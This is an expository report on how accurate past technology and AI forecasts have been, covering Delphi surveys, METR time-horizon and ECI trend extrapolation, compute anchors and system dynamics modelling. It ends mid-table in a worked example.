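Older forecasts were also more accurate for information technology than for other fields. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half of these forecasts were good and timely, but that about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication were correct. Albright's explanation is that these technologies had already been getting steadily better and cheaper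 by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. AI software also has such trends, which is some reason to expect forecasts about AI to be more accurate than forecasts about, say, new aircraft engines.

Japan, which has the longest record of national forecasting, has run a government Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking experts about developments over the following thirty years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a re-assessment of the first five surveys, which grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992. Expert panels classed each topic as fully, partially or not realised, and judged about 70 per cent to be at least partially realised.

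Most of that 70 per cent came from partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives results from about twenty years after each survey. For the first survey, 28 per cent of topics had been fully realised and 36 per cent partially, compared with 10 and 58 per cent for the fifth. The drop from 28 to 10 per cent does not necessarily mean that the experts got worse, because the later surveys contained more basic science and twenty years is early to judge a topic with a thirty-year horizon. Still, the 70 per cent figure is a poor guide for a planner who needs a predicted capability in full.

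In the Japanese surveys, too, a high share of forecasts about information and communication technology were fully realised, while those about transport and energy did poorly. The most common obstacle across all fields was technical difficulty, but in the fourth and fifth surveys about 30 per cent of the failed topics failed because another technology had replaced them. In 1992, experts expected an international ISDN network, which carries digital data over telephone lines, to reach almost every country by 2004. The internet became the global digital network instead. A hospital that planned around the ISDN forecast would have correctly anticipated its need for data links but bought the wrong equipment.

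### Arrival near the predicted date

The Japanese panels did not compare predicted and actual years, because it is often hard to say in which year a technology was "realised". *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Carie Mullins and others, 2013) used a stricter test, in which a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

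Kott and Perconti report that, under the 30 per cent rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those eleven or more years ahead did. The gap between that 14 per cent and Kott and Perconti's own 76 per cent comes at least partly from the scoring. If someone in 2000 predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct. Under the 30 per cent rule it would fail, because the permitted range runs from 2014 to 2026. If the technology appeared in 2024, the forecast would pass under the 30 per cent rule but fail under Kott and Perconti's scoring.

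Fye's team compared nine attributes of the forecasts, including the field and the type of publication, and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about timing, while expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Mullins later extended the work to 1,055 checked forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons again did best, but the attributes could not predict which individual forecasts would succeed.

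Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of long horizons only. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Researchers were able to check 435 of them, using the same 30 per cent rule. The main methods performed as follows:

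| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21 per cent of the time, so the experts appear to have done worse than chance. However, almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, RAND's 1964 Delphi study, and some were hard to interpret because they described things that seemed to exist already. One forecast was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The result is therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of a modern panel such as LEAP, which answers more precise questions.

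The lead of numerical trends also depends heavily on one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which had 19 successes in 28 forecasts. The other two documents that used numerical trends had 19 in 50, or 38 per cent, the same rate as models. Mullins found no statistically significant difference between the two methods, so the table gives little reason to prefer either.

Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing. The test does not support this for expert opinion, because it could only have shown that a method was worse than chance. The experts' 16 per cent was too close to the random baseline of 21 per cent, in too small a sample, to show that they did worse than chance. Muehlhauser does not find the random baseline convincing.

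The success rate barely changed for horizons beyond ten years. It was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years and 36 per cent at longer horizons. But the permitted error grows with the horizon, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one, so forecasts with the same success rate are less precise at longer horizons.

These figures give a designer a rough idea of how far to trust a single forecast date. Suppose an expert tells the satellite's designers in 2026 that a capability will arrive in 2038. Under the 30 per cent rule, the forecast succeeds if the capability arrives within 3.6 years of that date, between about 2034 and 2042. Of Mullins's technology forecasts, 37 per cent succeeded. If that rate applied here, the capability would be more likely than not to arrive outside that period or not at all.

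### Specialists over 25 years

Unlike these studies, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, compared people who answered the same questions with stated probabilities, over horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1988 Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose later forecasting tournaments produced the superforecasters, asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back this with a test explosion. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and also asked them about changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year forecasts had come due by 2022.

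On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. On borders they had no advantage, with 0.097 against 0.092. All these scores are much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 per cent, but that benchmark is easy to beat on the nuclear questions because most countries on the list never tested a weapon. Someone who answered zero to every 25-year nuclear question would have scored about 0.12. The nuclear specialists beat that rule by a wide margin at both 10 and 25 years, so they had some long-range skill.

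Forecasts on both subjects were less accurate at longer range, but the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders, where specialists had no advantage. Knowledge that helps at short range may therefore also slow the loss of accuracy at long range, though two subjects are weak evidence at best. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status during the whole period. Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if certain events had happened. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

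The researchers chose subjects that change slowly so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right. AI capability changes faster, so forecasting its state in 2040 is harder than judging in 1997 whether Sweden would have nuclear weapons by 2022.

### AI forecasts since 2024

No AGI forecast has reached its target date, and the AI forecasts that have been scored mostly concern benchmarks and cover less than two years. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared his own and other groups' forecasts with events up to October 2026. FrontierMath, the first benchmark in the table below, consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

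| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

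Todd had expected faster progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel did, so the typical forecaster was further off. The result on work tasks is weaker evidence, because estimates of AI-assisted work are so uncertain that measurement error could explain a gap of 1.7 percentage points.

The METR time horizon soon came close to the panel's forecast for the end of the year. In its eighth wave, in spring 2026, LEAP asked what the longest 80 per cent METR time horizon would be by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and was close to the other two, with more than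 seven months of the year left. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. They have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, and over these months such predictions happened to be closer to the truth.

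Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, equal amounts of progress tend to multiply it by equal factors, so the same progress that raises a score from 2 to 4 per cent may later raise it from 10 to 20, rather than to 12. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

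Todd assessed his own forecasts and chose which questions to discuss, so his article is not a systematic test of the panel. But he gives figures for his failures, and anyone can check the benchmark scores. Three of the outcomes he formally forecast fell within his ranges, and the other two came much faster than he expected.

### Mathematics

The largest known error in an AI forecast concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054, thirty years away. AI appears to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd cautions that formal validation could take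 several years, but adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median of 2054 does not mean that the respondents considered 2026 impossible. If a forecaster gives an even chance of an event within thirty years and treats every year as equally likely to bring it, the chance that it comes within the first 21 months is

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 0.04.

By this simplified calculation, the event had about a one-in-25 chance of happening so early. Well-calibrated forecasters should occasionally see events this unlikely, but a design team that had planned only for dates near the median would have had no time to react.

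Todd, who expected faster progress than most, was not much closer. He had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7 per cent, which, if the solution stands, gives a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance, in a forecast made in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is little evidence of how accurate his forecasts are in general, because among many public predictions a few will be right by luck.

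### From two years to twelve

Almost all the recent errors were forecasts that proved too late, but that is a weak reason for a designer to make every date for the late 2030s earlier. By the end of 2026, a forecast for 2054 could have been proved too late but not too early. If the same researchers had named 2040 for something that will take until 2080, nobody could know yet that they were wrong.

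The Japanese surveys are old enough to show errors in both directions. Just before the announcement of the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey expected scientists to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. Yokoo points out that the median of a Delphi survey can hide the few experts who see a breakthrough coming. But experts in the fifth survey expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and methods of preventing the spread of cancer by 2007, and neither had arrived when the panels reviewed the list. Experts had postponed the date for the cancer treatment in survey after survey.

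The RAND forecasts of 1964 were also wrong in both directions. The predicted events that did happen came on average six years earlier than the experts had said, but about two thirds of the predictions had not come true when Mullins checked them. Someone reviewing the study after only a few years would have seen some of the early arrivals and none of the failures.

The recent errors in AI forecasts are also not independent. Benchmark scores, the METR time horizon, revenue and mathematics all depend on the same models, and all benefited when progress sped up after 2024. Anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have underestimated most of them, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to five. If progress slows in 2030, forecasts corrected for these errors could prove too high.

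There is little evidence on whether forecasters who are accurate over months are also accurate over a decade. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the tournament that identified the superforecasters had horizons of one to six months. In Tetlock's study, specialists with an advantage at short range kept it over 25 years, and accuracy fell faster on the subject where they had no such advantage. On Todd's questions about AI, the experts did better than the superforecasters, so the superforecasters have no short-range advantage that could persist. This is a reason not to favour them on questions about AI in 2038, but it does not show that the experts will be right.

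Company leaders have the best recent forecasting record, but the same proportional error matters far more at long range. If events take three times as long as forecast, one expected in six months comes a year late, while one expected in twelve years comes 24 years late, more than two decades after the satellite has been retired. Nobody has yet tested whether the leaders' errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, stay at about a year or disappear.

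For a capability in software or mathematics, the record justifies giving more probability to early dates than the expert surveys do. An event that researchers placed thirty years away seems to have happened in under two, and a team planning for 2038 should have a response ready in case that happens again. The record is not a reason to rule out late dates, because the forecasts that could prove too early have not yet reached their predicted dates.

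Forecasts of slow economic effects have done better so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. However, assuming that the economy would carry on as before would have given the same answer, and that assumption is usually safe over a year or two. In Mullins's study, forecasts about the economy ten or more years ahead succeeded 18 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the six subjects, although about half of them came from games and scenarios, one of the weaker methods. The hospital group can draw some reassurance from the recent forecasts when it sets next year's staffing, but they do not help it estimate how many workstations it will need in 2038.

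## How far ahead can a trend be extended?

Extrapolation relies less on opinion than a survey of experts does, and needs fewer assumptions about causes than a simulation. But the forecaster still has to choose the measure, the years to include and the type of curve, and over twelve years a small change in one of these choices can multiply the forecast by several hundred.

### Exponentials, experience curves and S-curves

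The simplest choice is an exponential, in which a quantity changes by the same percentage every year. Moore's law is the best-known example. For the cost of any technology, its general form is

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt),

where μ is the yearly rate of change, negative if the cost is falling. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Rates vary widely between technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that solar modules have become about 10 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, while the price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years and nuclear electricity has become more expensive.

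In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright related cost to cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to a negative power, so each doubling of production cuts cost by the same percentage. Suppose each doubling makes a satellite processor 20 per cent cheaper. If cumulative production doubles every two years, there are six doublings in twelve years, and cost falls to 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent of its starting level. An exponential trend in which cost falls by about 11 per cent a year gives the same result. If orders slow and each doubling takes four years, cost after twelve years is 51 per cent of its starting level under Wright's law, but the exponential trend still predicts 26 per cent.

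The two laws therefore give different forecasts only when the growth of production changes, and historical data rarely distinguish them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate in forecasting tests. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction. A designer who uses Wright's law must also forecast production, which may be no easier than forecasting cost.

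Neither law has a ceiling. An S-curve does, and its usual form is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the date at which the curve reaches half of it, and k the early growth rate. At first the curve is almost exponential. The percentage by which it falls short of a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so early data contain very little information about L.

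Suppose the 50 per cent METR time horizon is 40 hours and doubling every four months. If growth follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4,000 hours, about two working years, the horizon would now be 1 per cent below the exponential trend. With a ceiling of 400 hours, it would be 10 per cent below. METR's confidence interval for one model in early 2026 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, far too wide to detect either gap. Yet with the lower ceiling, growth would slow sharply within about a year. With the higher one, the same slowdown would come just over a year after that, at ten times the level. METR does not use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings.

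### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals. They forecast costs from dates in the past, using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Using six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a year of unusually fast progress lowers the whole future path of costs. Fitting an ordinary trend line instead means assuming that costs return to the line after a good or bad year.

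If m is the number of past yearly changes, τ the number of years ahead and K the typical size of a yearly shock, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each year adds one, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so this term would remain even if the forecaster had unlimited data. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same error in every future year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

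Suppose the satellite's designers have seven yearly changes in transistor prices and want a price twelve years ahead:

12 + 144/7 = 32.6.

For one year ahead the result is 1.14, so the standard error at twelve years is about 5.3 times as large as at one year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with shocks of about 0.24. Over twelve years that trend reduces the cost to about one 400th. The standard error is 0.24 × √32.6 = 1.37, or a factor of about four either way. The designers can therefore expect a cost between one 100th and one 1,600th of today's, with about a one-in-three chance that the actual cost falls outside that range.

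The simple formula understated the squared errors by about half, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this widens the factor of four to about seven. For forecasts of more than eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

The two terms in the formula are equal when τ equals m. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the growth rate. The METR record covers about seven years, so an extrapolation from 2026 reaches that point in about 2033. An analyst who trusts only the faster growth since 2024 has perhaps three yearly changes to work from. At twelve years, the formula then gives 12 + 48 = 60, and four fifths of the variance comes from the uncertain growth rate.

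Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with longer records, up to sixteen years, the longest they could test well. This is a reason to use all the METR data only if the underlying growth rate has stayed the same, and in AI it seems to have risen.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. The fastest in the sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 0.84 a year in logarithms. On the same scale, the METR time horizon rose by about 1.2 a year even on its older, slower trend. If its shocks were as large as the sample's relationship implies for that speed, a twelve-year forecast from seven years of data would have a standard error of a factor of nearly 200 in either direction. This is only a rough guide, since the METR time horizon is not a cost and grew faster than anything in the sample.

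### Extending the METR time horizon

The choice of which years to fit the trend to mattered within months. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50 per cent METR time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. In January, Cotra allowed for some speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

Over twelve years the same kind of revision has a much larger effect. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe how two forecasters changed their estimates of the METR doubling time. Both had used a median of 5.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo moved to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5, because METR's updated set of tasks showed a faster trend, new models had kept up the pace and they had re-examined the older data. Twelve years is 144 months, so the estimates imply:

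| Doubling time | Doublings in twelve years | Growth relative to 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 26.2 | 1 |
| 4.5 months | 32 | about 56 times |
| 4 months | 36 | about 900 times |

Kokotajlo's implied figure for 2038 rose by a factor of 900 in response to a few months of new evidence. Two colleagues' figures still differed by a factor of 16, even though they were looking at the same data.

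The revision makes far less difference to forecasts of when the trend will reach a nearby level. In May 2026 the longest 80 per cent METR time horizon was about three hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week from there takes 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months at Kokotajlo's new rate and 20 months at the old one.

The hospital also needs an AI that can do a week of work at 80 per cent success and is on sale by the end of 2036, but its network is messier than METR's tasks. Naam's comparison implies that the 80 per cent horizon for research work inside OpenAI was only about 12 minutes in autumn 2026. Reaching 40 hours from there takes 7.6 doublings. The AI would be capable enough within the hospital's ten years if the horizon doubled at least every 16 months, less than half the speed of METR's older trend. The hospital can therefore use the trend without knowing the doubling time precisely.

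The hospital does need to know whether ordinary work improves at anything like that rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. Four months at one company is too short to establish a doubling time, but if the slow growth lasts, the hospital should give OpenAI's figure more weight than the benchmark. It must also allow time for a supplier to turn a capability into an approved product.

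### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen, so it can keep tracking progress after models reach the top of any single test. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with a score of 166.

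The best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, with scores rising about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

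A score of 166 would rise to 334 after twelve years at 14 points a year, or to 238 at 6 points a year. The faster rate adds about four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the slower rate adds not quite twice that gap. Nobody can translate either score into a list of jobs a model could do, because scores on this scale can only be interpreted through benchmarks that today's models have taken.

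The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, possibly because developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI could also have missed a change there, because it had only about a year of earlier data. Still, an AI running on a satellite's fixed power budget may work under conditions closer to WeirdML's than to those of benchmarks that allow generous computing and tools.

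The ECI has risen in a straight line while the METR time horizon has grown exponentially, although both measure much the same models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we can't tell from either shape whether AI itself is improving steadily or explosively. No scale of AI capability has equal units, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. For example, Fithian found that some tenfold increases in the METR time horizon are much easier than others. Designers should choose the measure closest to the job they have in mind, and should not treat a straight line as a sign that progress is predictable.

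### Why measurement is getting harder

A trend depends most on its latest points, and in AI those are now the least reliable. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November 2026 update. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America.

Longer tasks are necessary because the old ones have become too easy. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. Cotra gives this as the reason for the very wide confidence interval in early 2026, and she doubted that METR could create similar software tasks fast enough to keep up with the models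 through the year. Longer tasks also take longer to time, since a skilled person has to spend a month completing a month-long task.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust, but it could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, their completion times would understate the difficulty of long tasks, and the true doubling time could differ from the measured one.

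Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics problems. A trend in these tasks may therefore exaggerate progress on open-ended work that requires judgement, such as choosing a research direction, where a computer cannot check the answers. In one of METR's new tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Changing the tasks can also change what the trend measures. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new results generally fell within the old confidence intervals. But the new tasks were similar to the earlier ones, so there is less reason to expect the same agreement when new tasks call for judgement.

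The satellite's designers may also need 99 per cent reliability. METR does not publish a time horizon at that level because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 per cent, but the designers would be relying on that expectation instead of a measurement.

### Forecasts based on computing power

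Another approach extends trends in computing instead of benchmark scores. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then projects when a developer could afford that much. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, so these forecasts use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a developer spends ten times as much, gets twice as much computation per dollar and uses algorithms three times as efficient, effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 2 × 3 = 60.

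The best-known forecast of this type is Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, written at Open Philanthropy. It uses the human brain to estimate the computation required. The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs in thirty years of life, or roughly 10⁹ seconds. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹, is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution. Several of the anchors in between are based on the computation needed to train a neural network that, when run, uses about as much computation as a brain.

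Cotra weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution for the computation that transformative AI would require. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency to estimate how much effective compute would be affordable each year. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that it requires no more than that year's amount. This probability reached 50 per cent in about 2050.

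The forecast depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted because they are so far apart. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, getting from the lowest to the highest would take 34 years. Extending the compute trend therefore gives a date for transformative AI only if forecasters also judge how much compute it needs. Developers had passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ operations, by 2023 without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was too low, at least for the algorithms of the time, but the higher anchors remain untested.

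By 2022, Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. In November 2026, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implied superintelligence within a year. Her views changed because she saw AI systems improve, not because she had a better estimate of the brain.

Previous forecasters had used similar reasoning to reach earlier dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's processing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. By about 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

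Supercomputers reached the power Moravec had in mind by the date he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive with them, so the hardware alone was not sufficient. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not yet arrived. They are about two decades earlier than the medians in the recent expert surveys, but after the progress of 2025 and 2026 they look much more plausible than they did when the two men chose them. They are not independent confirmations of each other, since both rely on the falling price of computing.

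### Causes, inputs and policy

A trend fitted to past growth does not include the causes of that growth. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that the fast growth since 2024 might slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing, because a large share cannot grow tenfold as a small one can. The post sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, which shows no sign of that slowdown. The explanation may be wrong, or the slowdown may come later than the post suggested.

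Another possible cause, AI speeding up its own development, would make growth faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of research at Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier pace, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. If this effect continues, progress will outpace even an exponential curve. Forecasters cannot tell from a fitted curve which of these causes will dominate in 2032.

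A trend also does not show when its inputs will run out. Four technology companies invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. If that amount doubled every year, it would exceed the current output of the world economy within nine years, so spending will have to grow more slowly than that well before 2038. The effect on capability depends on how far better algorithms and cheaper chips make up for the slower growth in spending.

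Policy raises the same difficulty. Suppose governments limit the electricity available to AI data centres from 2030. An analyst who extends the ECI trend gets 334 for 2038 with or without the limit. She could choose a lower slope, but the right one depends on how much research developers could still do with the available power, and on whether AI had by then made that research more productive. To estimate it, she would need a model of how electricity, chips, research and capability affect one another.

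## How does a system dynamics model produce a forecast?

To estimate how an electricity limit in 2030 would affect AI by 2038, an analyst has to write down what electricity affects, what those effects change in turn, and how long each change takes. A system dynamics model expresses these relationships as equations. A computer starts from present values and applies the equations repeatedly, in small time steps, until it reaches 2038. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the equations describe the causes, so much of the work is testing them.

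### From a diagram to equations

Many modellers begin with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, more computing capacity might let researchers run more experiments, which add to algorithmic knowledge (the known ways of building and training AI). Better algorithms lead to better products, and the revenue pays for more computing capacity. This loop is reinforcing, because an increase anywhere in it leads to a further increase. There might also be a balancing loop, in which more computing capacity raises demand for electricity and therefore its price, so companies buy fewer chips and capacity grows more slowly.

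A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) note in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* that students often misread the plus sign, which also covers decreases, as when fewer chips mean fewer experiments. They tested 11 language models on turning written descriptions into diagrams and following instructions about them, and the best scored 92.9 per cent. The score is little evidence that the causes are right, because a language model could get full marks for a faithful diagram of a mistaken description.

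A diagram cannot show how fast a loop works or which of two loops will dominate. For that, the modeller needs stocks and flows, which Klu, Sethi and colleagues (2023), in *SDGym*, define as accumulations and their rates of change. Computing capacity, trained researchers and algorithmic knowledge are all stocks. The flows for computing capacity are the chips that companies install and retire each year. Pessoa, Naess and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution*, give the equation that connects them:

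Stock(t) = Stock(t₀) + ∫ [inflow(s) − outflow(s)] ds, with s running from t₀ to t.

A computer approximates the integral in steps of length Δt:

Stock(t + Δt) = Stock(t) + [inflow(t) − outflow(t)] × Δt.

If a company has 100,000 chips, installs 30,000 a year and retires 10,000 a year, it has 110,000 after six months. Stocks also give a system inertia. A ban on new chips would cut the inflow to zero at once, but the company would still have most of its chips a year later.

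The modeller also has to write an equation for every flow, using experts' estimates where there are no data. For example, chip purchases might depend on revenue, the price of electricity and how many chips the company already has.

### How loops and delays shape growth

A reinforcing loop on its own produces exponential growth. If a company reinvests enough to increase its stock of chips by a fifth each year, it will have almost nine times as many after twelve years.

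Now suppose the site has electricity for only a million chips, and the company slows its purchases as the site fills up. Its yearly growth rate might be

20% × (1 − chips / 1,000,000).

Growth is then 18 per cent a year at 100,000 chips, 10 per cent at 500,000 and 2 per cent at 900,000. This produces the logistic S-curve, and the modeller can take its ceiling from the site's electricity contract instead of guessing it from early data.

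Delays can push a stock past its target. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips, has 60,000 and waits two years for delivery. Each January it orders enough to cover its shortfall, without counting chips already on order. It orders 40,000 in 2026 and another 40,000 in 2027, because nothing has arrived yet. In January 2028 it has the 100,000 it needs, and a year later it has 140,000. Hayes (2012) reports that Forrester similarly attributed waves of hiring and layoffs in companies to managers who responded too late or too strongly to changes in sales or inventory. The number of trained researchers adjusts even more slowly than the number of chips, since students who enter a field during a boom may graduate after it has ended.

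### A worked model

A model with a single stock is enough to show why twelve-year forecasts of AI differ so much. Let A be AI capability, with a value of 1 at the start of 2026, and let it grow according to

dA/dt = 0.3 × √A × (1 − a + a × A).

The 0.3 sets the initial growth rate, 30 per cent a year. The √A term represents existing knowledge making research more productive, with diminishing returns. When capability is four times as high, the same effort achieves twice as much. The bracket is the research effort. Initially, a share 1 − a comes from people and a share a from AI. The number of people stays constant, while AI's contribution rises with capability. If a is 0.2 and capability reaches 6, the total effort is 0.8 + 0.2 × 6 = 2, twice what it was at the start. The numbers are illustrative, and A does not correspond to any benchmark. Published models of AI development add more variables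 to the same feedback loop.

With a = 0.2 and steps of one year, the computer calculates:

- year 1: 1 + 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 1.30
- year 2: 1.30 + 0.3 × √1.30 × 1.06 = 1.66
- year 3: 1.66 + 0.3 × √1.66 × 1.13 = 2.10

The correct value for year 3 is 2.25. The calculation falls short because each step uses the growth rate from the start of the year, but the rate rises during the year. Monthly steps give 2.24. By year 12 the yearly steps give 15.8 instead of 24, so a careful modeller keeps shortening the step until the answer stops changing.

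This equation is simple enough to solve exactly. Let u = √A. Then dA/dt = 2u × du/dt, and dividing both sides by 2u gives

du/dt = 0.15 × (1 − a + a × u²).

The solutions are:

- for a = 0, √A = 1 + 0.15t
- for a = 0.2, √A = 2 × tan(0.464 + 0.06t)
- for a = 0.3, √A = 1.528 × tan(0.580 + 0.0687t)

| Share of effort that scales with AI | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
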